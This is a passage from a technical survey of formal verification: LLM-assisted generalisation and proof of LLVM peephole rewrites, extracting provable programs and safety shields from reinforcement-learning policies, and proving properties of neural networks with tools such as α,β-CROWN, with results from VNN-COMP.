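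Each proposed rule goes through a syntax check and then through Alive2. Next, llvm-mca estimates how many micro-operations, the small internal steps of a processor, each side of the rule needs. LPG keeps the rule only if the right side needs fewer. Error messages, counterexamples and unfavourable micro-operation estimates go back to the LLM for another attempt, but only in the first stage.

Liao and colleagues tested LPG on 102 rewrites from LLVM's issue tracker and compared it with Hydra, which Mukherjee and Regehr built for the same task. Of these rewrites, 62 were reported after the training cutoffs of the models tested, so the models are unlikely to have memorised those answers.

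| Rewrites | Cases | Generalised by LPG | Generalised by Hydra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, from Hydra's own evaluation | 40 | 36 | 23 |
| Integer, newer reports | 41 | 38 | 12 |
| Floating point | 16 | 12 | Not supported |
| Memory | 5 | 4 | Not supported |
| Total | 102 | 90 | |

LPG succeeded on 74 of the 81 integer cases, including all 35 that Hydra solved. In those 35, LPG's rule was strictly more general in 22 cases and Hydra's in 2.

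Hydra searches for formulas that fit the original example, checks them with Alive2, and tends to stop at the first that passes. One rewrite replaces the test "16 AND (2 ≪ x) is not zero" with "x = 3". Hydra's version requires the first constant to be eight times the second, so the result is always x = 3. LPG's version accepts any two powers of two and calculates the matching x from them.

These success rates apply to rewrites that the tools can handle, because Liao and colleagues first kept only the cases that passed both Alive2 and the cost check. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to Hydra. Mukherjee and Regehr reported that it generalised 75% of the issue-tracker cases they tried, but it generalised only 23 of 40 in the rerun.

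### Why the training distribution stops mattering

For a compiler rewrite, the old code and the language definition determine which results are acceptable for every input. The mail agent's rule was harder to trust because nobody had written down the right decision for every message, so the evidence had to come from past messages. A compiler rewrite also only has to copy the old code's behaviour faithfully, which means that a correct rewrite preserves any bug in the user's program. Faithful copying was not enough for the support-ticket programs, because they inherited the agent's mistakes.

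Once the specification is complete in this sense, a candidate rule proved against it is correct even if the example behind it was unusual or the LLM had little basis for generalising from it. The proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, including those that no program has ever produced, so the rule stays correct if the distribution of those inputs shifts.

The results with different models fit this argument. Liao and colleagues ran LPG with four versions of the Qwen3 model on the 62 newer cases. The smallest version without step-by-step reasoning generalised 28 of them, and the largest with reasoning generalised 53. A weaker model produced fewer rules, but every rule had to pass the same checks.

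Menendez and Nagarakatte had earlier combined learning and proof in a system that infers preconditions. The system collects constants for which a rewrite works and others for which the rewrite fails, then learns a condition that separates them. A solver searches for a counterexample, and if it finds one, the system adds it to the examples and learns again. The final condition comes with a proof, so a poor initial sample can slow the search or make the condition less general, but it does not make the rule unsound. For 73 of the 174 rules with preconditions in their collection, the system found a broader precondition than the developers had written.

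A rule's usefulness still depends on the distribution of inputs. Mukherjee and Regehr applied a set of rewrites to a standard collection of benchmark programs, before and after Hydra generalised the rewrites. The ten most used rewrites applied 18,695 times before generalisation and 442,860 times after. These counts would be different for another collection of programs.

### Widths, loops and running out of time

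A proof for "every input" often covers only inputs of a particular size. Alive2 works with fixed widths, and a rewrite that is correct at one width can be wrong at another. For example, shifting a 5-bit number x left by 4 places and back again leaves only its last bit, so x AND 1 is a correct replacement. The same shifts leave the last four bits of an 8-bit number, so the replacement is wrong for x = 2. LPG therefore checks each width up to 64 separately. If only some widths pass, the LLM proposes a condition on the width. When Alive2 runs out of time in the first stage, LPG halves the widths and tries again, and a successful proof then covers only the smaller widths.

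Checking each combination of widths separately becomes slow when a rule involves several widths. Bhat and colleagues discuss a rule with three widths, which has 64³ (262,144) combinations, and say that Alive needs 18.5 hours to check them. They instead encode the widths as ordinary data in the formula, so one solver call covers all the combinations in about a second, though the proof still doesn't cover widths above 64 bits.

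They gave an AI agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) this faster verifier and 1,553 specific rewrites, and asked it to generalise the ones that looked cleanest. It produced 309 general rules, all of which passed. The agent could check its guesses as it worked and drop the bad ones, so this result is not a success rate.

Alive2 also checks only a fixed number of a loop's repetitions, so it misses errors that appear only in later ones. Proof assistants such as Lean avoid this limit. People write proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A proof by induction can cover any number of repetitions, and a proof about a width w can cover every width. However, writing these proofs has required a lot of expert work.

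The second paper by Liao and colleagues describes Trivet, a system that gives much of this work to an LLM. Ordinary code first generates a Lean theorem stating that the new code refines the old. It then splits the problem into cases according to where undefined behaviour can arise and proves the routine ones. The LLM (GPT-5.5 in the experiments) fills in the remaining gaps, using Lean's error messages to correct its mistakes. In parallel, the LLM looks for a counterexample, which ordinary code turns into a formal proof that the new code is wrong. Trivet accepts a proof of correctness only if Lean's kernel approves it, no gaps remain, the theorem is unchanged and the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. A mistake by the LLM can waste time but should not produce a false verdict.

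Trivet proved all 74 valid transformations in the test and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Of the 30 valid, loop-free cases with fixed widths, Trivet proved all 30 and Alive2 proved 20 within two hours. Half of those cases were in the test because Alive2 had not finished them within its usual ten seconds, so the comparison does not represent everyday use. On the easier half, Alive2 took less than a second per case, while Trivet took a median of almost eight minutes.

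One of the hard cases replaces the test (x ÷ y) × y ≤ x with "true", for non-negative whole numbers and division that rounds down. The test always succeeds unless y is 0, in which case the old code has immediate undefined behaviour, so any replacement is acceptable. Alive2 had not proved this for 32-bit numbers after two hours, while Trivet proved it in 339 seconds.

The transformation that Trivet failed to refute replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. The replacement violates the third condition of refinement, although it looks like the definition of multiplication. If n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never reads x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The LLM did not find this counterexample in its allotted attempts.

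Trivet's support for loops is also narrow. It handles loops of one simple shape, and only when the replacement has no loop.

### Floating point, memory and the written semantics

Ordinary algebra does not hold exactly for floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions and very large values. Computers round results, there are two zeros with different signs, and some operations return a special value meaning "not a number". In one of LPG's successes, the original rewrite replaces the test 2x − 1 = 0 with x = 0.5. The general version replaces 2x + C = 0 with x = −C/2, but it needs two preconditions that ordinary algebra does not. Halving C and doubling it again must give back C, which excludes values so small that halving loses information, and C times 0 must equal 0, which excludes infinity.

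LPG failed on 4 of the 16 floating-point cases, and Liao and colleagues list floating-point details among the hardest for it to handle. Hydra excludes memory operations, and also floating point because the solver often times out on it. Trivet doesn't cover floating point or memory operations either.

All of these proofs also assume that the mathematical description of LLVM is right. Liao and colleagues had to extend an existing Lean description before using it, including by adding immediate undefined behaviour. If they had described an instruction incorrectly, the kernel would have accepted proofs about the wrong instruction. The language also changes. Menendez and Nagarakatte wrote in 2016 that researchers were still exploring the subtleties of its undefined behaviour, and LLVM has since deprecated one kind of undefined value. Mukherjee and Regehr warn against moving rules between compilers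 because a rewrite that looks harmless can be wrong under another compiler's treatment of undefined behaviour.

### From a proved rule to working code

A proof about a rule does not cover the C++ code that a developer writes to carry it out. Hydra can generate this code automatically, but then the code generator must be trusted. Bhat and colleagues note that LLVM still has no way to run their 309 rules directly. In *Verifying Peephole Rewriting In SSA Compiler IRs*, Bhat, Hughes and colleagues (2024) present a Lean program that applies rewrites. They proved that if a rewrite is correct on its own, applying it inside a larger program preserves that program's meaning. This proof does not extend to LLVM's C++ code.

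In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that write the C++ by giving them 19 tasks that LLVM's developers had already completed. One task came from an issue report about shifting 4 right by x places and keeping the last bit, which gives 1 only when x = 2. The developer's patch covered every power of two, numbers such as 15 that are a row of ones in binary, and both of LLVM's kinds of right shift. The patch from OpenAI's Codex handled only one kind of shift and left out numbers like 15. It was narrower than the developer's, but other patches were wrong because they mishandled undefined behaviour. LLVM's existing tests rarely exposed such errors.

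To find them, Xu and colleagues systematically altered the test programs, ran each patched compiler on the results and checked its output with Alive2. Each check is a proof about one program, so the evidence about the patch as a whole is still statistical and depends on which programs they tried.

A rewrite counted as valid if it passed Alive2's check and did not increase the estimated cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6's patches were valid about as often as the developers' but improved substantially fewer programs. Gemini 3 Flash's patches improved a similar range of programs to the developers' but were valid somewhat less often.

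### Whether a correct rule is worth having

A replacement can be correct and still make programs slower. Hydra estimates running time with a simple table in which most instructions count as 1 and a division counts as 5. LPG uses a more detailed model, but Liao and colleagues applied it only to x86-64 processors, the type in most desktop computers and servers. Neither measures how fast a real program runs, which also depends on the chip and on what later stages of the compiler do to the code.

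The rule also slows compilation, because the compiler has to test its precondition everywhere the pattern might apply. Menendez and Nagarakatte therefore let developers choose between the broadest precondition and shorter ones that miss some valid cases. All of them are sound, so developers can choose based on how often each one applies and how much compile time it adds.

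## Replacing a neural policy with a program checked against a model

A controller is harder to check than a compiler rule, which can be judged on a single use, because each action the controller takes changes the situation it faces next. A policy chooses each action based on the current state. For a cart balancing a pole, the state might include the cart's position and speed, and the action might be a push to the left. Many policies are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator and the training procedure adjusts it to earn more reward. A single push is rarely right or wrong by itself. An engineer wants to know whether the pole will ever fall, which depends on the physics as well as the policy.

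A proof about a policy's behaviour needs an environment model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the policy acts. Manganaris and colleagues describe the classical form, a transition system, which lists the possible states, the actions, and the states that can follow each action in each state. Analysing such a model together with a neural network over many steps is often infeasible. Replacing the network with a small program makes the analysis much easier, but the program may behave differently from the network, and the proof holds only for the modelled environment.

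### Copying a network into a decision tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a trained neural policy. The tree selects an action through a series of tests, such as whether the pole's angle exceeds some value.

The obvious method is to record the teacher and fit a tree to its choices. But the tree will make small mistakes, and these lead to states that the teacher never visits. A driver who always stays in the centre of the lane provides no examples of how to get back there. VIPER therefore follows an earlier method called DAgger and collects examples along the tree's own path:

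1. The teacher plays, and the software records each state and the teacher's action.
2. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these examples.
3. The tree plays, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches.
4. The software adds these examples to the old ones and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. Let V(s) be the total future reward from following the teacher from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the total from taking action a first and then following the teacher. The weight of the state is

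w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the cost of the worst possible action. In the video game Pong, the weight is high when the ball is about to pass the paddle and close to zero when any move will do. VIPER samples its training examples in proportion to these weights.

Bastani and colleagues use an invented game to show why agreement with the teacher is a poor target. The player moves along a row of positions. The largest prize lies one step below a position near the left end, and a slightly smaller prize is at the right end. A policy that always moves left earns nothing, even though it disagrees with the teacher only at the position where it should step down. It would still score higher on agreement than a policy that always moves right, which disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the largest prize.

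On the Atari version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the teacher's perfect score. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. VIPER's trees may still be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. The Pong tree receives the positions and movements of the ball and paddle from other software instead of reading the screen, and a proof about the tree does not cover that software.

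### Verifying the tree

Each path through a decision tree is a list of simple inequalities, and the tree gives the same action everywhere in the region they describe. If the physics in each region is also linear, a solver can analyse many steps at once.

Bastani and colleagues tried this on a simplified Pong with known physics, in which the ball bounces off three walls and the player must stop it from passing the paddle at the bottom. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. Proving that the tree never loses only requires showing that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, because the same argument then applies again. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so 40 steps are enough for a trip down and back. They wrote these steps as a formula and used the Z3 solver to search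 for a start from which the ball does not return.

Z3 found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not fail from this start, so copying it into a tree had introduced the error, and the test games had not revealed it. The network might have had other failures, but Bastani and colleagues had no way to check. They fixed the tree by adding a node that chooses a safer action in the affected region. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked. For each repair, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the controller never loses.

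Other results relied more on approximations. In a task where a cart must keep a pole upright while moving right, a three-node tree achieved a perfect score. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

A perfect score also did not imply stability. A stable policy makes the cart and pole settle towards a balance point, rather than only keeping the pole from falling. In a version of the task without the movement to the right, neither the network nor its tree was stable. Bastani and colleagues had to train another tree, with a controller from control theory as its teacher, before they could prove stability for a small region around the balance point.

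Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong and could not prove that the tree wins. Instead, they calculated its robustness, which is how far the inputs can change before the tree changes its action. This took less than three seconds per state. For a comparable neural network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Robustness doesn't show that the action is good. For a simulated running robot, the extracted tree needed 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues report no proof about it.

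### Proofs that cover any number of steps

A proof that covers only ten steps is of little use for a controller that runs all day. The usual way to cover an unlimited number of steps is to find an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains no unsafe states and that the system can never leave once it is inside.

Suppose a controller manages a 100-litre tank that starts with at most 50 litres. Every minute, it adds 20 litres if the tank holds less than 60 and drains 10 litres otherwise. The set of all levels below 80 litres has three properties:

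- It contains every starting level.
- It contains no level at which the tank overflows.
- Every step from inside the set ends inside it. A level below 60 rises to less than 80, and a level from 60 to just under 80 falls to less than 70.

The level therefore stays below 80 litres after any number of minutes, and the tank never overflows. "Below 70 litres" meets the first two conditions but not the third, because 59 litres becomes 79. The tank still never overflows, but this set cannot be used to prove it. Much of the work in such proofs is finding a set that meets all three conditions.

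### A verified program as a shield

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, search for a program and its invariant together. A person first chooses the form of the program. For a pendulum that must balance upright, it can be a weighted sum of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The software adjusts the weights by random search so that the program acts more like the network in simulation, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. For a pendulum that starts within 20° of upright and must stay within 90°, with the same numerical limits on its angular velocity, the result was

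action = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity.

A solver then looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. The states where E is zero or negative form an inductive invariant.

If the solver finds no such polynomial, the system uses counterexample-guided synthesis, in which each failure the verifier finds guides the next proposal, as in Menendez and Nagarakatte's search for compiler preconditions. Zhu and colleagues' verifier is incomplete and can fail to find a proof without finding an actual failure, so they use "counterexample" for a starting state that no proof covers yet. The system repeatedly halves the region around that state until it finds a program and an invariant for the smaller region, then looks for another uncovered starting state.

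Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two variables. The first program was 0.39x − 1.41y, but its invariant left out the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. The method used that state to find a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, and the two invariants together covered every starting state. The final program uses the first formula inside the first invariant and the second formula elsewhere. The search for programs may never finish, but if it does, the final program is proved safe in the model.

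The proof does not apply to the network, which may act differently from the program. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the program as a shield. At each step, the environment model predicts where the network's proposed action would lead. If the predicted state is inside the invariant, the system takes that action. Otherwise, the program chooses the action, and the proof guarantees that this keeps the system inside the invariant. Differences between the program and the network can then affect performance but not the safety proof.

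The evaluation tested shields on 15 simulated control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The networks alone violated the safety requirement in eight tasks, and the shields prevented all of these violations. For a pendulum that had to stay within 23°, the network alone failed 60 times, and the shield overrode 65 of about five million decisions. In the hardest task, an oscillator with 18 variables, the shield overrode the network 93,703 times, about a quarter of them unnecessarily. The shields increased running time by 2% to 21%.

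Keeping the network was worthwhile because the programs were slower at the task. The shielded network brought a cart and pole to a steady state in an average of 681 steps, while the program alone took 1,913. The network also helped find the program. For a pendulum with a strict limit on the control force, Zhu and colleagues could not train a safe linear program directly, but they found one quickly when the network guided the search.

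The proofs can allow for disturbances, such as the changing curvature of a road, as long as these stay within stated bounds. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the bounds by fitting normal distributions to data. A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so disturbances can exceed any bounds estimated this way, and the proof does not cover those cases.

When the environment changes in a known way, the policy needs a new proof but may not need a new network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network trained for the old weight failed 77 times. Their system produced a new shield in 581 seconds, while training a network of this size took at least 1,500 seconds. But someone had to enter the new weight into the model. The shield checks only whether the predicted state is inside the invariant, so detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a separate guard.

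### Extracting a program from a network's internals

VIPER and the system by Zhu and colleagues use only the network's answers. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) present MIPS, which also uses the network's internal values. They applied it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each item to the next. If the hidden states fall into distinct clusters, MIPS can treat the network as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. MIPS then searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and writes them as a Python program.

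One network had learned to add binary numbers. Its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the output digit and the carry. The extracted program is essentially the method taught in school. The output digit is the XOR of the carry and the two input digits, and the program carries a 1 if at least two of those three values are 1. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof was possible because arithmetic defines the right answer for every input, just as the original code does when a compiler rewrites it. The proof covers only the program, not the network's answers on untested inputs.

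MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 small tasks that a network had learned with perfect test accuracy. It failed on some tasks because noise blurred the clusters, and on others because the network stored information in continuous quantities that do not form clusters. Michaud and colleagues leave transformers, the type of network behind current LLMs, to future work.

### Rule lists checked again in each environment

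A program proved safe in one environment may be unsafe in another. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for groups of related environments, such as buildings with different floor plans. An LLM writes a general list of rules, and a verifier checks the list against a model of each new building before the robot starts. The rules control the robot directly, so there is no neural policy they could differ from.

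In the main experiments, a simulated robot on a square grid has to visit three goals in order while avoiding an obstacle that patrols a fixed path. Each move has a 0.7 chance of going in the intended direction and a 0.15 chance of slipping to each side. A move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. Because the robot can slip, the requirements are minimum probabilities. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, follow the right order at each stage with probability at least 0.8, and avoid the obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7.

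Probabilistic model checking calculates such probabilities from the model instead of estimating them from test runs. Suppose the robot is next to a goal, with a wall on one side and the obstacle on the other, and a collision ends the attempt. If the robot keeps trying to move to the goal, its probability p of getting there satisfies

p = 0.7 + 0.15p, so p = 0.7 / 0.85 ≈ 0.824.

The 0.7 is the chance of reaching the goal immediately, and the 0.15p covers slips into the wall, after which the robot tries again. PRISM, the model checker in this study, solves the same kind of problem for all of a map's states at once. It calculates a lower and an upper bound for each probability, and the system accepts a rule list only if the less favourable bound meets the requirement.

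The rules use features such as whether a move brings the robot closer to the next goal, hits a wall, or risks a slip onto the obstacle's path. The first rule in the list that allows any move decides what the robot does. The rules' conditions can contain no numbers except 0 and 1, which stops the LLM from writing the coordinates of a particular map into a rule.

The LLM receives a few small maps, and PRISM checks the LLM's rules on those maps. If a requirement fails, the LLM is given the rule that led to the failure and the risk of each available move. In one early attempt, the probability of avoiding the obstacle before the first goal was 0.187 instead of the required 0.7. The LLM then added "not risky" to a rule that had allowed a dangerous move. After several rounds, the software tries small edits of its own, such as removing a rule or swapping two neighbouring ones.

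Before each run, the system checks its current rule list on the new map. If the list fails, the system checks the others in its library, and if none passes, it prompts the LLM for a new one. Arya and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical map on which the current list reaches the second goal before the third with a probability of 0.793, below the required 0.8. No other stored list passes either, so the LLM writes a new one based on this map and the three maps used for the old list. The new list achieves 0.822, so the system deploys it and adds it to the library.

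Testing would need more than 13,000 simulated runs to tell 0.793 from 0.8 with reasonable confidence. But the refusal also depends on where somebody set the limit, since a list at 0.793 is hardly more dangerous than one at 0.8. The accepted list can still fail this requirement in 17.8% of runs. "Verified" here means the calculated failure rate is within an agreed limit, and for collisions that limit is as high as 30% on the way to each goal.

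Arya and colleagues compared the rule lists with other controllers on maps they had not used for training. The table gives the average share of maps on which each type of controller met every requirement. The structured maps follow set layouts, such as rooms joined by doors.

| Controller | Random maps | Structured maps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with the same features | 77.0% | 60.2% |
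| Decision trees with the same features | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| Decision trees with raw coordinates | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The training maps were at most 11 × 11, and the test maps went up to 20 × 20. Rule lists from two other LLMs passed on 68% to 94% of the maps. Much of the advantage comes from the features, which were hand-written for each task, since trees that used raw coordinates almost never worked on a new map. The rule lists' lead over trees with the same features was not statistically significant on the structured maps. In a Mars rover scheduling task, the rule lists and the raw-coordinate trees both passed every test. In Pac-Man, no controller passed on games longer than 20 steps. The limit on being caught was very strict for the long games, only 0.009 above the best achievable value at length 50.

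Checking a stored rule list took a median of 2.7 seconds. Using PRISM to compute a fresh strategy for a single map took 15 to 103 times as long. Writing a new rule list took even longer, a median of 808 seconds, so it saves time only if the list is reused. On the structured maps, the time saved made up for the time spent writing a list after about nine 10 × 10 maps or three 14 × 14 maps. Over three sequences totalling 36 runs, the stored lists were enough for 30 or 31 runs, depending on the initial library, and new lists raised this to 34 or 35.

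The system checks the rule list against each new map before the robot moves and rejects it if it fails, so nobody has to assume that the list generalises. The 91.3% measures how often a list is usable, not the probability that a deployed list meets its requirements. In Pac-Man, the system postponed 13 of 36 games because the list failed the check. It could have computed a new strategy for each of those games instead, but this option was switched off in the experiment.

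The guarantee still depends on correct translation of the rules and features into PRISM's language. Arya and colleagues tested the translation software on small models and compared PRISM's results with those of a second checker, but they did not prove the software correct. They also assume the model of each new map is exact, including the slip probabilities. A small error can matter when a result is close to the limit. In the example with the wall and the obstacle, suppose moves really succeed with probability 0.65 and slip to each side with probability 0.175. The robot's chance of reaching the goal is then 0.65 / 0.825, or about 0.788, below the required 0.8. PRISM would still report 0.824, because it uses the model's probabilities, and the system would approve the rule.

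## Verifying the neural network itself

Sometimes nobody can extract a program that does the network's job. A network that recognises objects in camera images takes thousands of pixel values as input, and no short list of conditions on individual pixels would reproduce its answers. If such a network stays in use, the remaining option is to prove properties of the network itself.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the specification for a network f in terms of a set X of inputs and a property ψ of the output. The verifier has to decide whether

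for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

In practice it looks for a counterexample and proves the property by showing that there is none.

The most studied property is local robustness. Here X contains one image and all images that differ from it by at most ε in every pixel, and ψ requires the same class for all of them. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) also considers attackers who can arbitrarily change a few pixels or one rectangular patch. Other input-output properties define X by physical quantities, for example as all situations in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Neither kind of property covers behaviour over time, which depends on the whole control loop and requires an environment model to verify.

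### A network with two units

Many networks are built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A very small example is

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2.

Suppose the task is to prove that f(x) is at least −0.5. The property is true, because f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1.

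Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range for each quantity in turn. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range contains every true output, so the method is sound. But the range is too wide to prove the property, because the method bounds each term separately, without requiring both to use the same x. An output of −1, for example, would require x to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second.

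Splitting the inputs at x = 1 and keeping formulas in x solves the problem:

- If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is 0, so f(x) = x, which is at least 0.
- If x is between 1 and 2, ReLU(x − 1) is x − 1, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

In both cases f(x) is at least 0, and therefore at least −0.5. Two cases cover infinitely many inputs.

### Why the problem is hard

Das and colleagues call a unit unstable if its weighted sum is negative for some inputs in X and positive for others. Once a verifier assumes a sign for every unstable unit, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming can check it exactly. But each unstable unit has two possible signs, so n of them produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

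Many of these cases are impossible. If x in the example ranged from −1 to 2, both units would be unstable, but only three of the four combinations could occur because x can't be both below 0 and above 1. Exact solvers save time by discarding impossible combinations early. Reluplex, the verifier that was slow on the Pong network in the previous section, does this by extending the simplex method for linear programming. Other tools use a general solver for mixed-integer programs, with a yes-or-no variable for each unstable unit.

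The 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Searching for a counterexample is a problem of this kind. The problem is in NP because a linear program can quickly confirm a correct guess of every unit's sign.

The proof that verifying a neural network is at least as hard as any problem in NP translates logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, each clause offers three alternatives, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause can become the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues,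 2025) describes a benchmark that uses a similar translation, with two extra units per variable to rule out values between 0 and 1. A single hidden layer is enough. A verifier that was fast on every such network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

NP-completeness describes the worst case as networks grow, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin add that the exact difficulty is still unknown for networks that use smooth functions instead of ReLU. The ReLU case is decidable, unlike many questions about programs in general, so a complete verifier would always finish given enough time and memory.

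### Linear bounds and branching

Modern verifiers avoid most of the splitting by enclosing each unstable unit between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. A method called CROWN combines these lines through all the layers, so the final bounds are linear formulas in the original inputs. In the example, z is x − 1, l is −1 and u is 1. The upper line is then x/2 and the lower line is λ(x − 1), which gives

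x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x − λ(x − 1).

The left side is never below 0, which proves the property without any splitting. The upper bound is 2 when λ = 0, but exactly 1, the true maximum, when λ = 1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically to find the tightest bounds.

In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs add up, and even the best slopes may not settle whether the property holds. Complete verifiers then use branch and bound. They split the problem in two, either by fixing the sign of one unstable unit or by dividing the input region, and recalculate the bounds for each part. They discard any part whose bounds prove the property and keep splitting the others until they complete the proof, find a counterexample or run out of time. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this for thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues observe that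 the best tools have converged on this combination.

### How far the tools reach

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The table gives the 2025 results for the main set of 16 benchmarks.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
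|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

The first three columns of numbers use the exact check. With the tolerance, a counterexample counted even if it fell short of violating the property by up to a millionth. Missing counterexamples also count as wrong answers.

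α,β-CROWN, the 2025 winner, solved 2,575 instances. The same 16 benchmarks contained 2,709 instances in 2026, so if their sizes changed little, it solved roughly 95% in 2025. That share is weak evidence about networks in general, because 1,080 of the instances concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, but some of its 18 properties let only one pixel change, which may leave few units unstable. Two transformers that classify images had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Another benchmark included transformers that generate images. Its networks had between 500,000 and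 68 million parameters, but only five inputs. Current LLMs, which are also transformers, have billions of parameters.

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Like every other verifier, it belongs to the trusted base of any proof it produces.

Even moderately sized networks can be hard to verify when the properties are realistic. For one 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with methods that make robustness easier to prove. He gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per robustness question, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, about 5%. On the worst of the six networks, it ran out of time on 14.3%.

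Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work between two graphics processors, using techniques for training large models. Splitting the calculations halved the peak memory but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. Splitting only the stored weights saved 34% to 39% of the memory on wide networks and gave exactly the same bounds as one processor. During branch and bound, however, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes, which this method does not divide.

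Das and colleagues tried to save time by reusing parts of old proofs. If a verifier has already proved that every state in some region of a middle layer leads to an acceptable output, any new problem whose states fall inside that region needs no further work. A larger region covers more new problems, but it also has more unstable units, which may make the bounds too loose to prove anything. Their system predicts when reuse will save time and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier reuse method.

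When exact methods can't be used, some tools give a probabilistic guarantee instead. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode that does this by running the network on sampled inputs. This mode works for large networks of any design, but it allows exceptions that a proof would rule out.

### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

Verifiers contain bugs like other software, and a false proof is hard to notice. When two tools disagree at VNN-COMP, the organisers run the claimed counterexample through the network. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes uncorrected. Some benchmarks therefore use problems with known answers. In the 2025 version of SoundnessBench, every instance contained a counterexample that ordinary searches would probably miss, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. SobolBox can give false proofs even without a bug, because it estimates the output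 range from samples.

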